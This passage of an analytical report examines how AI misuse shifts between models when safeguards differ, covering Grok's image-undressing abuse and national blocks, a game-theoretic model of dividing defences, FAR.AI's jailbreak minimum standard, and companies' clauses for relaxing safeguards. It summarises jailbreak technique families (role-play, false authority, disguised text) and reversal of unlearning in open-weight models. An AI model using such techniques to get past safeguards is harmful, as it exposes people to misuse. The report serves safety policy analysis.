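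The specialist sites have also made it harder to cut off their payments, a method that proved effective against spam sellers. Some show a familiar card checkout but convert the payment into cryptocurrency, which makes it harder for card companies to identify the seller. The sites' web services are more concentrated, with Cloudflare helping to deliver about 58 per cent of the sites. The Institute thinks a few such providers could disrupt much of the industry, but warns that operators can quickly move to others.

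### Blocking by country

Restrictions on Grok also varied by country. Indonesia blocked it entirely on 10 January and Malaysia did the next day, according to *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026). X itself blocked only images of real people in revealing clothing, and only in places where such images were illegal, including Britain. On 15 January, the Associated Press could still make images of people in bikinis with a free account based in California.

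In principle, this is a good test of whether uneven regional protection moves misuse. Researchers could compare requests from Britain with those from a country without the block, before and after 14 January. They could also check whether people in Britain, Indonesia or Malaysia began using VPNs to appear to be elsewhere, or visited specialist sites more often. None of the published counts of Grok's images divide them by country.

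The blocks would be hard to evaluate even with such figures. X banned Grok's account from editing photographs in this way everywhere on the same day, so a fall in Britain could be due to the worldwide rule. Beyond that rule, the national blocks added protection only against newly generated pictures. The locations of X accounts are also unreliable. CIR looked up the 20 accounts making the most requests and found full or partial locations for 16, spread across at least ten countries. One claimed to be in the United States but had connected through X's Russian Android app, and since this was before the blocks, the user had some other reason to hide their location.

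British users who were blocked had plenty of alternatives. On 1 April, 163 of the Institute's 181 sites were accessible from Britain, and only two of those verified that visitors were adults. Britain accounted for 3.1 million visits to the ten busiest sites from December to February, about 2 per cent of the total. The Institute gives only this three-month figure, which can't show whether British visits rose faster than visits from elsewhere after the block.

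British law left a similar gap within Grok. CIR noted in January that the Online Safety Act appeared to cover Grok as part of X but not Grok's separate website. The regulator's power over a picture could therefore depend on where the user made it.

National blocks also depend on the location of the person making the image, not the person in it. Someone in California could presumably generate a picture of a British politician that a user in London could not, and post it where people in Britain would see it.

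## How to divide defences when attackers can choose their target

A defender who can't protect everything has to guess how many attackers would switch targets. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, researchers worked through this problem for terrorism, where a government guards many sites and an attacker picks one. Their reasoning also applies to AI misuse, but people still disagree about how to divide defences there. Some would concentrate on the most capable models, and others would raise the minimum standard for all models. A third group would protect victims instead, because weakly protected models will always exist. AI companies have reserved the right to relax safeguards that their rivals don't match.

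### Defending against an attacker who watches

In the basic model, the defender moves first and divides a budget among several targets. The attacker sees the allocation and attacks the target with the highest expected gain. *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007) starts with sites that the defender must protect separately, then adds three complications. The defender may also be able to pay for measures that protect every site, such as intelligence. Part of the threat may not respond to defences, as with natural outbreaks of disease. And the defender may not know which targets the attacker prefers.

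In *Choosing What to Protect*, Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007) find that a defender sometimes does best to leave a target undefended. Sometimes the defender should prefer a target to be more vulnerable even if making it safer would cost nothing, because the extra protection would send attackers to a target where an attack would do more harm.

Bier (2005) gives the example of a hypothetical technology that makes buildings invulnerable to attack but is so expensive that only those with more than 100 storeys get it. If terrorists respond by attacking buildings of 99 storeys, the owners of the tallest buildings gain a great deal but society gains very little.

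The defender does best by making the attacker's best option as poor as possible. *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"* (Powell, 2009) derives this rule for a general version of the game. Following the rule usually means strengthening the most attractive target until the next one is equally attractive, then strengthening both.

### A worked example

Suppose a successful attack does 10 units of harm at target A and 6 at target B, and is worth those same amounts to attackers. The defender has one unit of defence to split between the targets. Each target's share of defence lowers the chance that an attack there succeeds by the same amount, so 0.3 of a unit cuts it from 100 to 70 per cent. There are two attackers, and *a* is the share of defence that goes to A.

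If one attacker can attack only A and the other only B, attacks on A succeed with probability 1 − *a*. B gets the remaining defence, so attacks on B succeed with probability *a*.

*expected loss = 10(1 − a) + 6a = 10 − 4a*

The loss is lowest when *a* is 1. Putting everything on A stops the attack there and leaves a loss of 6 at B.

If both attackers can switch, they both choose the target with the higher expected harm.

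*expected loss = 2 × the larger of 10(1 − a) and 6a*

Putting all the defence on A now sends both attackers to B, for a loss of 12. The defender does better by moving defence to B until the targets are equally attractive. That happens when 10(1 − *a*) = 6*a*, so *a* is 0.625. Each attack then does an expected 3.75 units of harm, for a total of 7.5.

Real attacks are a mixture of mobile and fixed. Let *m* be the share that are mobile, with the rest divided equally between A and B. Putting everything on A gives a loss of 6(1 − *m*) + 12*m*, or 6 + 6*m*, while the 0.625 split gives 7.5 whatever *m* is. Putting everything on A is therefore better when less than a quarter of attacks are mobile, and the split is better when more than a quarter are. An allocation between these two is never better than both, because the loss changes linearly from one to the other.

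| Defence on A | Defence on B | Loss if no attacks are mobile | Loss if 25% are | Loss if all are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 7.5 | 12 |
| 0.625 | 0.375 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 8 | 8.5 | 10 |

A defender loses 1.5 more than necessary by wrongly expecting every attacker to switch, and 4.5 more than necessary by wrongly expecting none to switch. Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, found a similar imbalance using estimated terrorism losses for 47 American urban areas and a budget of $675 million. Planning for attackers who adapt was generally better, even when they were well over 50 per cent likely not to adapt.

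The 25 per cent threshold depends on the values of the targets. In this model, spreading protection becomes the better choice when the mobile share reaches (A − B) ÷ (A + B). That would be about 5 per cent if B were worth 9, and 67 per cent if B were worth 2. So when targets are close substitutes, as two leading chatbots are for many purposes, even a few mobile attackers are a reason to spread protection. When the alternative is much less useful to an attacker, the defender can concentrate on the more valuable target.

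### Hidden defences and costly switching

The attackers in the example can see how the defender has split the defence. If they couldn't and chose the more valuable target instead, both would attack A. A defender who had put the whole defence there would lose nothing, at least until the attackers learned from their failures and tried B.

Hiding the split doesn't help against attackers who reason as well as the defender. They can target A in 37.5 per cent of attacks and B in the rest, which gives an expected harm of 3.75 per attack however the defender divides the unit.

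Secrecy is more useful when a defence comes in pieces that the defender can't split. Bier's example is air marshals, who can guard only some flights. If a single guard stands visibly at A, both attackers go to B and the loss is 12. If the guard is hidden and chooses A with a probability of 62.5 per cent, the expected loss falls to 7.5. Similarly, an AI company's investigators can examine only some accounts closely.

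Bier argues that a defender who has protected the right targets should normally say so, since this pushes attackers towards targets where they would do less damage or persuades them to give up. A defender who has protected the wrong targets has more reason to keep quiet. Strengthening a weak target can also reveal that it was weak, a dilemma that Powell analyses in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (2007). FAR.AI's public ranking of AI models puts pressure on the companies at the bottom, but it carries a similar risk because attackers can use it to choose which models to try. FAR.AI shared the full transcripts of its successful attacks only with the companies affected.

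The example also assumed that attackers can switch targets freely. Suppose instead that each attacker starts at a different target and that switching reduces its payoff by 2. The defender can then put 0.75 on A without driving its attacker away, because that attacker gets 2.5 whether it stays or moves to B. The total loss falls to 7. If switching reduces the payoff by 6 or more, the defender can put everything on A and its attacker still gains nothing by moving. Making it harder to open new accounts or move between services therefore reduces harm directly and lets defenders concentrate their other safeguards.

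Some attackers may give up. If any attack costs them 4, the 0.625 split makes both targets unprofitable and the loss falls to zero, while putting all the defence on A still leaves B worth attacking. Bier finds that as the cost of attacking rises, defence first becomes more valuable, because it can then deter people, and later becomes less valuable, because few people would attack anyway.

### Many targets and many defenders

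One unit of defence spread evenly across ten targets worth 10 each reduces an attacker's chance of success at each from 100 to only 90 per cent. A shared measure would be better if it cost the same and reduced the chance of success everywhere by more than 10 per cent. Bier concludes that defending many equally attractive targets one by one is hopeless. Defenders should protect the few that attackers are most likely to choose, or make attacks more costly in general.

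Defenders who act separately may also spend the wrong amount. In Bier's model, two owners who each protect their own target spend too much, because each gains by diverting attackers to the other. The model assumes that owners bear the losses from successful attacks on their own targets. But when someone uses a chatbot to plan a fraud or break into a hospital's network, most of the harm falls on people other than the chatbot's developer. AI companies may therefore spend too little on safeguards, even though each might be glad to see attackers go to a competitor.

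### Concentrating on the most capable models

Concentrating defences makes most sense when an attacker needs help that only a few models can give. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) takes this approach, covering biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research. It counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. A model that reaches the "High" level of ability in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity needs strong safeguards against misuse before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards even during development.

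In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. If Astra refuses to help someone, they can't get equivalent help from most other models. In the example's terms, A is worth far more than B, so it makes sense to concentrate defences on A even if many attackers are mobile. Catastrophic harms are also so large that a small reduction in their probability may be worth more than stopping thousands of minor frauds.

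The main weakness of this approach is that it leaves out harms such as scams and fake nudes. No single one comes near OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but together they hurt a very large number of people. OpenAI notes that its safeguards also address lesser harms, so the question is how much effort those harms should get. The advantage may also be temporary, because open-weight models have recently matched earlier hosted ones within months. Protecting the best models may therefore delay misuse rather than prevent it, though a delay is still valuable if somebody uses it to strengthen other defences.

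### Laws with a size threshold

Some AI laws concentrate protection in a similar way, but they use model or company size as a proxy for danger. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, passed in 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and imposes its fullest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, though the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. OpenAI (2026) has published a separate governance framework explaining how it meets the California law and the EU's code of practice.

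A size threshold spares small developers the cost of rules written for large ones, and regulators can check a model's size more easily than they can measure its danger. But *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that size is no longer a perfect measure of a model's abilities or risks. As developers find more efficient ways to train models, dangerous abilities can appear below a fixed threshold. Developers may also choose to stay just under it, which would save them money without making their models any safer.

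The law's effect on attackers depends on how useful the best model below the threshold is to them. If that model is much weaker for the task, the law can reduce harm even when every attacker is willing to switch, but if it is almost as good, the threshold mainly affects which company they use. A propagandist who needs only fluent text will probably find an adequate model below any threshold that lawmakers are likely to choose.

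### Raising the minimum

If attackers look for the least-protected model that is capable enough, making the best-protected model even safer achieves little. Suppose five companies have equally capable models that each help with half of harmful requests. If four of the companies cut that rate to 10 per cent, an attacker who can switch freely will use the fifth model and still succeed half the time, until the fifth company cuts its rate too.

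This is the argument for a minimum standard like FAR.AI's. Timm and colleagues define the standard as reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards that prevent any known or easily discovered version of a specified set of attacks from reliably getting dangerous help. It covers help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The set of attacks has 67 basic techniques, such as role-play, false claims of authority and disguised text, which people can combine in more than 100 million ways.

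According to Timm and colleagues, companies can meet the standard with publicly described methods that several of their competitors already use, such as separate filters that check a model's inputs, reasoning and answers. They also stress that a model can meet it and still be insecure, partly because the standard leaves out adaptive attacks.

FAR.AI's results also show why a minimum should cover each kind of harm separately. In expert-guided tests, Grok 4.3 had ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons and Grok 4.5 had none, but Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3 in each of the other four areas. An average across all five areas could have hidden this, and better protection against biological weapons would not stop someone planning a cyberattack.

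Getting everyone to take part is difficult. FAR.AI can publish results but can't compel a company to improve, and the company with the weakest safeguards may be the least interested in joining. Open-weight models are a greater problem, because users can remove whatever protection the developer supplied. Özcan and colleagues note that one company can freely publish the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release openly. They propose that developers release advanced models openly only with credible evidence that they can manage the risks. Even if governments adopted that rule, people would still have the models they had already downloaded.

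A minimum standard can still do a lot of good without covering every model. If the remaining weak models are less capable, harder to run or unknown to most attackers, attackers who move to them are worse off. The formula in the worked example suggests that a common minimum matters most among the few leading hosted models that attackers can easily substitute for one another.

### Protecting victims and choke points

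Anyone who doubts that every developer will cooperate has reason to work on protecting the people and systems that attackers would harm. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) explains why some weakly protected models will probably remain available. Developers have tried to make open-weight models forget dangerous knowledge, but researchers have reversed this by training the models on fewer than 100 examples. Modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

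A patched computer is harder to break into whichever AI model the attacker uses. In October 2026, OpenAI argued in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that defenders have a short time to find and fix weaknesses before the ability to exploit them becomes widespread. It wants governments to require AI developers, the services that run models for others, and users to secure the systems they control. OpenAI also wants defenders to have access to advanced AI, which it sells, so it has a commercial interest in this approach.

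Cybersecurity suits the argument unusually well, because one fix to a popular program can protect everyone who installs it. Victims of other kinds of misuse are harder to defend. No software update can stop a lonely person from trusting a scammer, and a woman can't make her existing photographs impossible to alter. Protecting potential victims one by one faces Bier's problem of too many targets. It also shifts the work from the companies that supply the tools to the people harmed by them.

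Choke points avoid some of this, as when banks stopped taking payments for counterfeit software. The rented servers that run the largest open-weight models may be another choke point. Hosting companies that monitored for serious misuse could restore some of the control the developer gave up, but they couldn't monitor smaller models that run on a home computer.

### Sharing information about attackers

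Sharing information about attackers can also protect many targets at once. In 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. Sharing can work between different kinds of company too. A tip from Meta about fake African news pages led OpenAI to the ChatGPT accounts behind them.

Suppose one company bans a group that is preparing a cyberattack and tells its competitors how the group operates. The group can still open an account elsewhere, but it can no longer rely on being unknown there. This makes switching harder, which the worked example showed to be valuable. Companies could also learn how often people switch by comparing serious refused requests, with users' identities concealed, to see whether the same request soon appeared on another service. That would be much better evidence of displacement than any single company has.

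Sharing also has limits. The services that need warnings most may not take part, and there is no company to warn when somebody runs an open-weight model privately. A shared list of suspects can also spread one company's mistake to all the others, as a shared database of extremist material can. Companies should therefore probably share attack methods more freely than names, though with some care, because a detailed warning can help other attackers.

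### Relaxing safeguards that rivals don't match

Every safeguard blocks some scientists and security researchers who have good reasons for asking, and it may send customers to a competitor. If everyone it blocks can get the same help from a rival, it has these drawbacks without preventing any harm. It may even do damage if it helps a less careful company gain customers and influence.

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and assess whether it would meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause attracted criticism. The clause may change, since OpenAI was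 rewriting the whole framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Other companies have made similar reservations. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 allowed it to consider weaker safeguards if another developer reached the same level of dangerous ability without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. Google DeepMind warned in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Both companies have since revised these documents.

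The argument for relaxing a safeguard is strongest if nearly all the harm it prevents moves to a less protected rival. If only 60 per cent of the prevented incidents reappear there, dropping the safeguard would bring back the other 40 per cent. Some refused users give up, and others find that the rival's model isn't good enough for what they want to do. To meet its own condition about overall risk, OpenAI would need to estimate how many users fall into each group. No published study provides that estimate for any AI model.

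Safeguards could also keep getting weaker as companies respond to one another. Each company can correctly argue that relaxing its own safeguards adds little to the total risk, but if several do so in turn, the total increase may be large. OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards stronger than its rival's slows this but doesn't stop it, because the rival may relax again.

Common rules would remove much of the pressure. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI has proposed that developers show their safeguards are adequate before their AI exceeds agreed capability limits, partly because a company that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors.

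### How a safety case counts prevented harm

A company can defend its choice of safeguards with a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system's risk is below a stated limit. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a company might write one for the risk that novices use an AI assistant to cause large-scale harm.

The developer pays skilled testers to get past the safeguards and records how long they take to obtain answers to a set of harmful requests. Because the testers keep their accounts when they break the rules, the developer adds the time a real user would need to get round a ban. Experts then estimate how long novices would be willing to spend on an attack and how likely they are to succeed after a given time. Safeguards reduce the risk by using up time that novices would otherwise spend on the attack.

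*risk = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success*

The average includes novices who give up after a few weeks and those who persist for months. The developer calculates this risk with no assistant, with an unprotected assistant and with a protected one. The risk that the protected assistant adds is its figure minus the figure with no assistant.

Suppose, using invented figures, that attackers make 20 attempts a year. Each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success with no assistant, 15 per cent with an unprotected one and 6 per cent with a protected one. The expected successes per year are then 1, 3 and 1.2. The protected assistant adds 0.2 successes a year compared with having no assistant, and its safeguards seem to prevent 1.8.

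This calculation leaves out users who go elsewhere. If half of the 20 novices turn to a rival's unprotected model, which gives them a 15 per cent chance of success, the total is 2.1 successes instead of 1.2. The safeguards then prevent only 0.9 successes, half as many as the calculation suggests. The developer's claim may still be correct, because the safety case covers only its own model and the extra successes come from the rival's. But a regulator who added up the harm that each company claimed to have prevented would overestimate the total.

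Clymer and colleagues also assume a fixed number of attempts a year. That leaves out attackers who arrive because a competitor has tightened its safeguards, and people who try only because misuse has become easy. The second omission matters when safeguards fail. In one of their simulations, a universal jailbreak appears and the risk takes three months to pass the limit, so a developer who responds within a month acts in time. This result assumes that the jailbreak attracts no new attackers. The craze for using Grok to undress people in pictures grew enormously within days, which suggests that the assumption could be badly wrong for some kinds of misuse, though planning a large-scale attack takes far more commitment than asking for a picture.

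Developers could add both effects by estimating how many people switch in each direction and how many an easy opportunity attracts. They would have to guess most of these figures for now, but a range of guesses would be more informative than implicitly assuming zero. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still describes safety cases as an aspiration, at least for training its models.

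### Leaving some people less protected

Minimising total harm can mean deliberately leaving some people with less protection. In the example with immobile attackers, total harm is lowest when all the defences go to A, and all the remaining harm then falls on B. People at B might reasonably object that their safety should not depend on how much their neighbours have to lose.

American states argued over how to divide counter-terrorism grants. Congress guaranteed every state 0.75 per cent of the money, and Wyoming received more per person than New York. Bier notes that when a journalist asked officials from small states about their relative risk, they spoke instead of their citizens' right to the same kind of protection as people elsewhere. But equal spending doesn't guarantee equal benefit. Bier, who favours spending according to risk, quotes an official from a rural county in Washington state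 who said, "We're getting stuff we won't use."

Once more than a quarter of attacks in the example are mobile, the split that minimises total harm is also fair, in the sense that an attack on either target does equal harm on average. With no mobile attackers, a split that equalises average harm causes 1.5 units more total harm than the minimum, so someone has to decide whether protecting the people at B justifies the extra harm. Dividing the defence equally, so that attacks are equally likely to succeed at both targets, causes more total harm in either case.

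Whether favouring A is justified also depends on what the 10 and the 6 represent. If A has more people, favouring it treats each person alike, but if A's users are richer or bring in more advertising revenue, as Facebook's North American users did, favouring it gives some people's safety less weight.

When an AI model has weak safeguards in less common languages, ordinary speakers are harmed too, so those languages are worth protecting whether or not attackers switch to them. A minimum standard could help, but only if it applied to each language separately, because a model that passes in English may still fail in Hausa.
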